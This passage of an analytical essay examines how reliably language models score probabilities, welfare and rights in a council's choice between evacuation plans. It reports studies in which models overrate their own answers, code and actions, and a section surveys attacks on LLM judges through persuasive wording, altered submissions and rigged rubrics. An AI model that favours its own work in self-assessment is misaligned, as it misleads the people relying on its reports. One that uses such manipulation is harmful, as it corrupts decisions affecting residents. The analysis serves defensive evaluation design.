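| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.40 |
| All | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.20 |

We measure calibration by comparing each forecast with the frequency beside it. The forecasts of 0.2 were right on average, and the forecasts of 0.6 were 0.2 too high. The expected calibration error is the sum of these gaps, each weighted by the share of forecasts that had it, which is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. When forecasts take many different values, researchers sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency in that bin.

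The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p(i) - o(i))²

Here p(i) is the forecast, and o(i) is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The model's score is 2.20 / 10 = 0.22. Someone who knew only that three evacuations in ten cause a serious injury, and answered 0.3 every time, would have scored 0.21. The model scored worse than that even though injuries were more common after its higher forecasts. Changing each 0.6 to 0.4 would have improved its score to 0.20.

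*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong 2026) applies the Murphy decomposition to language models. The decomposition expresses the Brier score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed frequency, resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency. Reliability here is 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and the Brier score is 0.02 - 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22.

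Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random case with an injury got a higher forecast than a random case without one, counting ties as half. The AUROC here is 0.62. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, which means it doesn't discriminate.

Coherence means that probabilities for related events obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of an injury and of no injury must add up to 1. Anyone can check this without waiting for outcomes, but a model that always answered 0.9 and 0.1 would pass even if those probabilities were inaccurate.

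Ten forecasts are far too few to test calibration. Even if the true risk in the second group were 0.6, two or fewer injuries would occur about 32 per cent of the time.

### Stated probabilities

Most calibration tests measure how well a model's confidence in its own answers matches how often they are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions on subjects such as science, logic and reading comprehension. The models' confidence averaged 88 per cent, but 79 per cent of their answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, which can arise simply because confidence varies too little with difficulty.

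One of the six sets, LifeEval, comes closer to the risk estimates in an ethical procedure. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability. The models' average probability was 34.2 per cent for the one-year margin, where the correct figure was 9.6 per cent, and 80.5 per cent for the 20-year margin, where the correct figure was 92.0 per cent.

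The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. But 61 per cent of the reasoning models' probabilities, and 91 per cent of the chat models', were multiples of 0.05. A model that reports only such multiples cannot give any value between 0.10 and 0.15, and the council's decision changes at an injury probability of 0.1375.

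Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict before trying each of 1,140 programming tasks whether they would solve it. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models predicted more accurately only within the Claude family.

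They then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models chose roughly rationally given their own probabilities, with some aversion to risk, but accepted too many contracts because those probabilities were too high. An external rule that maximised expected profit from the same probabilities would probably have made the same mistake. After several failures in the same conversation, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and began to make money, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed.

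In another test, on longer programming tasks, reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models. Their advantage on LifeEval may therefore be limited to questions where they can work out the probability.

Low discrimination, where a model's probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones, is a worse problem than overconfidence. A designer can correct probabilities that are always too high but can't add information that they lack. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six frontier models misjudged an author's age, five of the models stated confidence that was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's.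 A council that has a model draft a plan should therefore probably ask about the plan's risks in a new conversation.

Language models' forecasts of public events contain some information. Li, Li and Cong asked six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to news. On events after the models' training data ended, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 for a constant forecast. Newer versions did no better than older ones. This setup understates what current systems can do, since a forecaster would normally look up the facts. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026 that AI models had probably matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of real-world forecasting.

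### Hindsight, base rates and conjunctions

Jhang ran four further experiments, on the same models as in the anchoring work, to test whether the models' probabilities respond to evidence as they should. In the hindsight experiment, the models estimated how likely an outcome was in each of 90 everyday situations. In separate prompts, they were told that the outcome had happened and asked what probability they would have given it beforehand. People usually overstate that probability once they know the outcome. The conjunction experiment compared the probability the models gave to two things together with the probability they gave to the less likely one alone, and measured how much higher the first was. A positive difference in any single case is incoherent.

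| Average shift (percentage points) | Hindsight, told to set the outcome aside | Further rise without that instruction | Conjunction minus single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | -2.3 | 48.3 | -1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | -3.2 | 3.9 | -1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | -1.9 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | -4.0 | 0.9 | -1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 49.6 | 9.6 |
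| Qwen3 8B | -7.8 | 54.1 | 13.0 |

Most models overcorrected slightly when instructed to ignore the outcome. Without that instruction, three models' estimates rose by about 50 points, perhaps because they treated the question as being about something already known. If a calibration check uses the council's old files, and those files record how each evacuation ended, the model will look far more accurate than it would be on a new evacuation.

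The conjunction error, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, affects any procedure that scores detailed stories of harm. A resident can't be more likely to fall on the stairs and need hospital treatment than to need hospital treatment. The two weaker models often violated this rule when they estimated each probability in a separate prompt. When one prompt asked for all the related probabilities, their estimates for the conjunction no longer exceeded those for the single event on average, and the stronger models' estimates for the conjunction fell by 2 to 3 points. Individual cases can still violate the rule even if the average difference is below zero.

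In the base-rate experiment, the six configurations had to give the probability that someone has a condition after a positive test. If 1 per cent of people have it, and the test flags 90 per cent of those who do and 10 per cent of those who don't, the answer is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 8.3 per cent. People often give a much higher figure, but all six configurations were almost exactly right. Jhang later put similar numbers into prose and tried several response scales. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B, which had done well on the structured version, was off by 26 points on average, and GPT-4o mini by 16. The error for gpt-oss-120b with reasoning was less than 0.1.

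In the last experiment, a model judged which of two options was better for someone. Labelling a randomly chosen option as the current arrangement changed the average judgement by less than 2 points.

### Asking for several weighted estimates

A designer who distrusts a single number might ask the model for several estimates, each weighted by plausibility, and average them. Jhang gives an example in which GPT-6.1 Sol estimated how likely a keen hiker was to be both a lorry driver and a member of a birdwatching club. Its estimates were 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925 per cent and the plain average is 2.3 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent the model gave when asked for one number.

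Jhang tested whether the weights help by comparing four prompts on Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6. In one task, the models updated a probability on evidence. In the other, they combined the success rates of two groups, which the prompt gave either as success rates or as the equivalent failure rates.

| Average error (percentage points) | One estimate | Step-by-step arithmetic | Several estimates | Several with weights |
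|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on evidence | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Combining two groups | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between success and failure wording | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking the models for weights raised the errors by 2 to 4 points. When Jhang averaged the answers from the last column without their weights, the errors changed by less than 0.07 points, so the arithmetic of weighting didn't cause the increase. The models evidently produced worse estimates when they also had to produce weights, though the experiment doesn't show why.

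This result may not extend to the strongest models. In Jhang's pilot data on base rates, using the weights cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's error from 5.89 points to 0.88. These tasks also have answers that a model can calculate, which is why step-by-step arithmetic did so well, but a model can't calculate the injury risk of an evacuation this way.

Prompting the model to give coherent probabilities didn't make them more accurate. For questions with three mutually exclusive answers, the average error was 8.7 points when the prompt required the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, and 7.4 points when the model answered freely and code rescaled the numbers afterwards.

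### Rare and severe harms

The probabilities of the harms that matter most in an ethical procedure are often the hardest to check, because those harms are rare. If each plan has a 1 per cent chance of causing a death, the council has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no deaths after carrying out 100 plans. Reviewing only the evacuations that went badly doesn't solve this, because a model that always predicts disaster would score well on them.

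The Brier score is also a poor measure of forecasts for rare events. Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent. A forecast of 5 per cent adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected score. A forecast of 0.1 per cent adds 0.009² = 0.000081, although it understates the risk tenfold. A logarithmic score penalises the two errors much more evenly, at 0.036 and 0.020 bits.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid the shortage of cases by using simulated worlds. They run a city-building game to a certain point, describe the city to the model, and ask about later events, including disasters. They then restart the game 1,000 times from the same point and count how often each event occurs. This gives a good estimate of the event's true probability, which is not available for real events.

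Researchers tested 24 models on 940 events whose true probabilities were at most 5 per cent and averaged 1.5 per cent. Every model overestimated them, with average forecasts ranging from 5 to 30 per cent, and always answering 5 per cent would have been more accurate than any of the models. More capable models overestimated less. In a strategy game, the average forecasts were 13 to 34 per cent for events with an average probability of 2 per cent. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting that each model allowed, so these figures may not show the models' best performance.

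Some of this error is unavoidable, because Lee and colleagues selected the events by their true probability. A forecaster who can't distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one should give both something in between, and those estimates will then look too high for every event in the rare group. The models also saw only a summary of each world. But in the strategy game, 15 of the 24 did worse than a baseline that used the frequencies of similar events in other games, so missing information can't explain all of the error.

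The models made the opposite error when they estimated how large something would become, and guessed too low. A quantity should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. In the strategy game's longest forecasts, it did so 56 per cent of the time. For real American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, cases exceeded it in 82 per cent of forecasts made 20 weeks ahead. A procedure that multiplies the probability of a disaster by its severity may therefore combine a probability that is too high with a severity that is too low, and the two errors will not necessarily cancel.

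### Scores with no outcome to check

Unlike probabilities, welfare and rights scores cannot be checked against outcomes, and more data would not change this. Researchers instead compare the scores with the opinions of a panel or the consensus of experts, or check whether the scores are coherent with one another.

*EvalMORAAL* (2025) takes the first approach. It correlates models' moral scores with answers to the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys, and treats those answers as the ground truth. A high correlation shows that a model's scores reflect what people in each country tend to approve of, but not that those people are right. If most people in a country approved of an unjust practice, a model that rated it as wrong would do worse on this measure.

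Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. Suppose a panel gives three plans rights scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.72, and the model gives them 0.75, 0.65 and 0.57. The correlation is perfect, but applying the council's threshold of 0.70 to the model's scores would exclude two plans that the panel's scores would allow.

A stricter test compares a model's probability of choosing an option with the share of people who choose it. Sauter and Schirmer found that the models that most often agreed with the majority were not the closest to people's proportions. Claude 4.5 and GPT models gave nearly one-sided answers to dilemmas that divided people, while some small models, such as Llama 2 7B, came closer to the human split. The researchers call this overconfidence, but here the word describes a mismatch with people's opinions, not with how often the model is right. If 60 per cent of people favour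 an option, it doesn't follow that the option has a 60 per cent chance of being right, so a model that is certain of it may simply disagree with the other 40 per cent.

Experts may have thought harder about the question than a survey panel, and can point out facts or arguments that others missed. But they have no record of verified moral predictions to show whom to trust, as weather forecasters do for the weather. They also disagree most on the cases where their judgment would be most useful. The Welfare Footprint Institute cites a study of animal welfare hazards in which 24 experts agreed very little. If the council tests its model only on cases where experts agree, it learns little about how the model handles close cases.

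Checking scores for coherence requires no outside authority and can expose mistakes, since two contradictory scores can't both be right. But it can't show that a coherent set of scores is correct. For example, a model that always counted tenants' interests at half the value of owners' could rank every plan consistently. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests consistency by checking whether a verdict survives a change in the order of the options, and validity by checking whether it withstands a user's slanted premises. It found that training models on moral arguments that the models had graded themselves made them more decisive but also more easily swayed. Its other test of validity asks for the moral of a fable and compares the answer with a reference, so it again measures agreement with somebody's judgement.

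A designer can avoid part of the problem by replacing a moral score with a prediction. The model could estimate the probability that an appeals board will uphold a resident's complaint, or how satisfied residents will say they are after six months. The council could check these forecasts against what happens. The council would still have to decide whether the board protects the right people and whether satisfaction is what it means by welfare.

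### Losses implied by decisions

Researchers can infer a model's values from its choices instead of asking about them, but they need to know what the model believes. Suppose a doctor diagnoses an illness after weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm. If she thinks the illness has a 30 per cent chance, her diagnosis implies that she considers a missed case at least 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks the chance is 60 per cent, the same diagnosis implies a ratio of at least only 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67.

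In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of an illness and, in a separate prompt, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They then found the relative losses for missed cases, false alarms and deferrals that best explained the decisions, given the probabilities. They also asked the models directly what losses they would use.

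| Decisions that match (%) | Stated losses | Implied losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 |

The implied losses had an advantage in describing the models' decisions, because the researchers fitted them to those decisions. Even so, the stated losses described the decisions poorly, usually exaggerating how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. A designer who asks a model how bad each error is and puts the answers into a decision procedure may therefore get decisions quite unlike the model's own. Those decisions could be better or worse, since there is no reason to treat either set of losses as the right one.

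Beliefs and values were also hard to separate within a prompt. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probability of illness, the models deferred less, as if they now assigned a greater loss to deferring. The corrected probability alone did not predict how much the decisions would improve (correlation -0.26), but it did when combined with the change in implied losses (0.75).

A procedure that multiplies probability by severity needs a probability estimated without regard to severity. If a scoring model raises plan A's injury probability from 0.10 to 0.15 because the injury would be severe, the council's rule counts the severity twice, and plan B wins without any new evidence about the risk. Keeping the two values separate also helps the council trace a bad decision to its source. It can check the probabilities against outcomes, but only the council can decide whether a loss has the wrong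 weight.

In the medical cases, at least, mentioning the losses when asking for the probability made little difference to the results. Telling the models which losses to use for the decision usually moved the implied losses in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. It moved them in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. If the council writes its weights into code outside the model, it doesn't have to rely on the model to apply them.

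## Deliberate manipulation of the scores

Errors on honest inputs are only part of the problem, because some of the people who supply a scoring model's inputs care which option wins. In the council's choice between two evacuation plans, these parties could affect the scores:

| Party | What it can change | What it could gain | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the case description, such as the contractor | Wording, emphasis and omissions | The contract for plan A | Its own report and any published rule |
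| Supplier of documents, such as injury records | Which figures reach the file | A good result for a client | Its own documents, rarely the rest of the file |
| Author of the prompt, such as an official or software vendor | Criteria, scale and examples | The result its department or customer prefers | The prompt, the test cases and the scores |
| Model that scores its own plan | Both the plan and the score | Possibly nothing | Its own draft and often the rival plans |

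A model that scores its own plan can distort the result without any motive, just by rating the plan too highly. Its developer may have a motive, though, if the council pays for plans that win.

Whoever writes the prompt is best placed to manipulate the scores, because the prompt affects every score and its writer can try out changes before anyone else sees them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies of the security of models that act as judges. In one of those studies, attacks through the prompt succeeded 15 percentage points more often than attacks through the text the model was judging.

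### What a published formula gives away

Anyone who knows the council's rule can work out which score to change. Suppose the honest scores include a 0.15 probability of serious injury for plan A, and plan A loses to plan B by 58 to 59. The contractor needs slightly more than one extra point for plan A to win.

| Plan A's score | Honest value | Value at which A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare gain | 70 | Above 71 |
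| Probability of serious injury | 0.15 | Below 0.1375 |
| Severity of the injury | 80 | Below 73.3 |
| Rights score | 0.74 | No change helps |

The contractor needs the formula to know which score to try to raise. A small rise in the welfare score is probably the easiest to obtain, so the contractor would emphasize the comfort of the temporary flats. If the rights score had been 0.69, just below the threshold, the contractor would have written about consent instead.

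Openness helps auditors for the same reason. An auditor who sees that one point of welfare decided the case can ask someone with no interest in the result to rewrite the description, and then score the new version. Over many decisions, an auditor can also check whether unusually many plans score just above 0.70 on rights. Scoring models tend to give round numbers anyway, so the fair comparison is with plans that nobody had a reason to promote. If the rule is secret, residents can't make these checks.

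Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to, because an interested party can learn from the scores. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested two versions of a commercial judging service from Alibaba without knowing its prompts, rules or defences. Simple attacks barely moved the scores. A more elaborate attack, developed using only the returned scores, raised the overall score of a flawed answer to about 8 out of 10 in both versions. In one version, it also sometimes lowered the score to about 1. This result comes from a single answer, so it shows only that such an attack is possible.

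Still, openness protects the council only if somebody does the audit. The contractor benefits from the formula immediately, but an auditor may not look at the file until the residents have moved.

### Persuasion and honest testimony

Much of the manipulation in a case description would look like ordinary writing. In their study of Reddit posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested six short persuasive cues on the same four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each altered post contained one cue.

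| Cue in the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The narrator admits having behaved this way before | 12.1% |
| Other people blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| The narrator defends their own conduct | 11.0% |
| The other party has behaved this way before | 10.6% |
| The narrator criticises their own conduct | 10.5% |
| Other people support the narrator | 9.1% |

The average was 10.8 per cent, against 7.5 per cent for irrelevant edits, so the cues added only about 3 percentage points. They also moved the verdicts in particular directions. Social proof, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", raised blame on the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest shift of any cue. Admissions of past behaviour also raised it. Self-justification often backfired, increasing verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points.

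In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. When the post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models blamed no one. When it ended instead with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. But some of these edits also removed an expression of doubt or regret, so the models may have been reacting partly to its absence. If the pattern holds more widely, a contractor would do better to admit a small past mistake than to praise the crew.

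These cues are hard to separate from honest testimony because they can contain real evidence. Friends who say that someone overreacted may know the people involved, and a history of similar behaviour is relevant to blame. How much such a statement should count depends on who might have written it.

Suppose a council reads in a file that most residents accept plan A, having previously thought this as likely to be true as false. Honest writers would include the statement in 80 per cent of cases where it is true and, by mistake, in 20 per cent of cases where it is false. If all writers are honest, the council should be 80 per cent confident that the statement is true. But if half of all writers have a stake in the plan and would include the statement whether or not it is true, it will appear in 90 per cent of the true cases and 60 per cent of the false ones, and the council should be only 60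 per cent confident (0.9 / 1.5). The scoring model can't make this correction from the text alone, because honest writers and writers with a stake use the same words.

Persuasive language also raises models' scores when it has no value as evidence. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added flattery, appeals to authority and similar language to mathematical solutions. This raised models' scores for wrong solutions by up to 8 per cent on average, and warning the models about persuasion did not remove the effect.

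A contractor can also mislead without persuasive language or false statements. If three of its ten past evacuations caused serious injuries, it can describe the other seven in detail. The council could make this harder by requiring contractors to list every evacuation from the past five years on a form. It could also give the same verified facts to two writers, one arguing for the plan and one against it, and score both descriptions. If the plan's rights score is 0.78 in one and 0.66 in the other, the writer's choices alone can determine whether the plan passes the constraint. This test directly measures how much a writer can manipulate the score, and nobody needs to know the correct rights score to run it.

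### Attacks in submitted text

Li, Xu and their co-authors also tested cruder manipulation, in which someone alters a submission to fool the model that judges it. They applied 15 kinds of attack to deliberately poor translations, summaries, code and answers to knowledge questions. The attacker, much like the council's contractor, could change only the submission, not the prompt, and could not see rival submissions.

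The most effective attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time when four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, scored each translation separately. When the models instead compared the altered translation with a good one, they failed to choose the good one 51 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure exaggerates the danger. An attack counts as successful if the score rises at all relative to a separate measure of the submission's quality, so an attack that damages the submission can succeed even if the score stays the same. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83 per cent of the time on average, but the average shift, after allowing for quality, was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 92 per cent and 0.26. Even GPT-5's shift would equal 12 points of welfare in the council's rule, four times plan A's original lead.

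The defences involved a trade-off. The table gives results for translations. The last column shows the share of harmless texts that a filter accepted or, for the other defences, how well harmless texts kept their original scores.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal use preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | |
| Change how the text is divided into tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Filter out improbable text | 22–28% | 40–43% |
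| Have a language model screen the text | 27% | 67% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 62% | 93% |

Screening by a language model gave the best balance, but a council that used it might reject a third of its honest reports. The warning had almost no effect on the attacks. The rest of the prompt mattered much more. Under one attack, replacing one common prompt with another raised Mistral 7B's failure rate in comparisons from 37.5 to 96.3 per cent. A designer can't learn how robust a scoring model is without testing it with the actual prompt.

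In an experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues describe, attackers evaded single defences 32 to 67 per cent of the time, but a committee of seven models with different designs reduced their success to as little as 10 to 19 per cent. In the same experiment, attacks worked 27 to 44 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and 50 to 68 per cent on open models.

Most of these tests concern ratings of quality, where a reference answer shows that the score is wrong. It is unclear how far the same attacks would move a welfare or rights score. Li, Xu and their co-authors found that, under attack, judges failed in about 70 to 74 per cent of comparisons between summaries, but in only about 30 per cent for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Like judgements of summaries, ethical scores weigh several loosely defined qualities, so they may be among the easier scores to move.

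SafetyAnalyst's lower accuracy on adversarial requests is evidence closer to ethics, but it concerns verdicts on requests and doesn't show how far any score moved. The defences may also transfer badly, because a filter for improbable text wouldn't catch a well-written, one-sided report. These attack studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may resist the known attacks better.

### Changes to the prompt

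The closest evidence on harm scores concerns manipulation by whoever writes the prompt. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to edit the written criteria by which Qwen3 14B chose the better of two chatbot answers. The edited criteria had to do at least as well as the originals on a standard benchmark. On a different set of cases, the edited criteria reduced the model's accuracy at choosing the less harmful answer by up to 27.9 per cent, and at choosing the more helpful one by up to 9.5 per cent.

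Al Masoud and colleagues report that independent evaluators rated the biased versions of the criteria above the originals, so reading the criteria would probably not have exposed the problem. Ding and colleagues also tried adding correctly judged examples, using several judges, and checking against more benchmarks. Each measure weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

A vendor could therefore show the council a prompt that looks sensible and scores well on a benchmark but still favours the wrong evacuation plans. The council needs its own test cases, with agreed judgements, that the prompt's author has never seen. It should rerun them after every edit, including edits that seem only to clarify the wording.

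### Models that score their own proposals

The council might also ask the scoring model to draft a plan C and then score it beside the others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in a similar arrangement. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it.

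| Model | Extra places for its own answer | Score for its own answer minus the others' average (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | -0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other models did but ranked them more than two places higher, presumably because it marks everything strictly. In the council's procedure, strictness that lowers every plan's score equally wouldn't change the ranking, but it could push a plan below the rights threshold. A designer therefore has to check both the scores and the rankings.

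Removing the scoring criteria left the bias about the same, at 1.26 places. Showing who had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding the authors' names is not much of a safeguard.

Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed their comparison with physicians' judgements, so nobody knows whose rankings were better. A model may write to fit its own idea of a good answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by using requirements that a computer can check. When code failed a requirement in a programming test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

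Even this may not be favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a model should count as biased only if it prefers its own wrong answer more than an equally wrong answer from a similarly capable model. A model that misunderstood a question when answering it may misunderstand it again when marking. On this account, almost 90 per cent of measured self-preference comes from judges' difficulty in assessing the answers. For the council, a repeated mistake would do the same damage as favouritism. If the model overlooked the residents who can't use stairs when it drafted plan C, it would probably overlook them again when it scored the plan.

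Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose sets of story elements from a fixed list and rate one another's choices from 1 to 7. This task has no correct answer, which makes it more like ethical scoring. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the choices' quality and the judges' strictness, and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same scores.

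But a set scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had chosen it. The difference is about 7 per cent of the scale, or 7 points of welfare for plan C. Authorship can also matter when it is only implied. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an action as less risky when they have just taken it than when they see it in a new conversation.

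The council should therefore have a different developer's model score plan C, in a new conversation and with no mention of who wrote it. A panel of models would also help, though Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduce self-preference without removing it. Pairwise comparisons seem to resist outside attacks better than separate scores do, which is a reason to use them if the council mainly distrusts its contractors. But they produced the most self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests of whether answers followed instructions, so a council that lets the scoring model draft plans has a reason to avoid them.

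## How errors in the scores pass through the procedure

An error in a score may come from chance, the wording of a prompt, or a contractor with a stake in the outcome. Its effect on the final choice depends on how the decision procedure uses the score.

### Sums, thresholds and products

In the council's rule, an error in the welfare gain W passes straight into the total. The rule multiplies an error in the probability of injury p by the severity S, and an error in S by p. If the three errors are small and independent, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is roughly

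σ²(total) = σ²(W) + S² × σ²(p) + p² × σ²(S)

Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 4 points for W, 0.035 for p and 10 points for S. For plan A, the variance of the total is then 16 + 7.8 + 1 = 24.8, which is a standard deviation of about 5 points. Severity has the largest error but contributes the least, because the rule multiplies it by 0.10. A designer who wants a more reliable choice should work on the welfare score first.

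Suppose the true totals are 62 for plan A and 59 for plan B, and each measured total has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The measured lead then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2 ≈ 7.1 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the measured lead is negative about 34 per cent of the time, and the council then picks the worse plan.

This assumes that the errors in the two totals are independent. The same model scores both plans, so some of its errors will affect both, and these shared errors cancel when the rule compares the totals. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the lead falls to 3.2 points and the chance of a reversal falls to 17 per cent.

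Errors in the scores don't cancel at a threshold. If plan A's true rights score is 0.74 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold of 0.70 is 0.8 standard deviations below the true score, and the rule wrongly excludes the plan about 21 per cent of the time. A plan with a true score of 0.66 would wrongly pass equally often. Plan A must also win on the total, which it does 66 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, plan A passes and wins only 52 per cent of the time (0.79 × 0.66), although it is the better plan by the council's own standards.

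Multiplying scores compounds their proportional errors. Suppose a procedure multiplies a probability of 0.10 by a severity of 80 and by 50 people affected, which gives 400. If each factor is 20 per cent too low, the product is 0.08 × 64 × 40 = 205, or 49 per cent too low. If each is 20 per cent too high, the product is 691, or 73 per cent too high. Independent errors would rarely all be in the same direction, and if each had a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the product's would be about 35 per cent. But a scoring model's bias against a plan may raise all three factors at once. And if one factor is wrongly scored as zero, the product is zero whatever the other factors are, much as in Zadeh's example.

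### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest score introduces another error, even when every score is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. An option can come first because it is good or because the error in its score happened to be favourable, and choosing by score doesn't separate the two cases.

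*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's overestimate is at least zero on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options. The table gives Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, and converts them to points, assuming an error of 5.

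| Options | Winner's overestimate (standard deviations) | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the mistake to the simulation in that paper. For three options with values one standard deviation apart, the corrected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22, and the rule picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent.

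If every total is subject to the same amount of error, the plan with the highest total is still the best guess, so the council should choose it despite the curse. The curse matters when the council compares the winner with a fixed standard, for example if it will evacuate only when the total exceeds 55. With ten plans, a winner whose true total is 50 could easily score above 55.

The curse also favours options with noisy scores. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand:

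adjusted total = m + (total - m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true total of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true totals, and σ is the error in this plan's total. Suppose m is 55 and τ is 5. If plan A is an unfamiliar operation with an error of 8 points, its total shrinks from 62 to 57.0. If plan B is routine, with an error of 3 points, its total shrinks only from 59 to 57.9, so plan B ranks higher. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to know these distributions. The council could estimate them from past plans if it has enough, but it never observes a true total.

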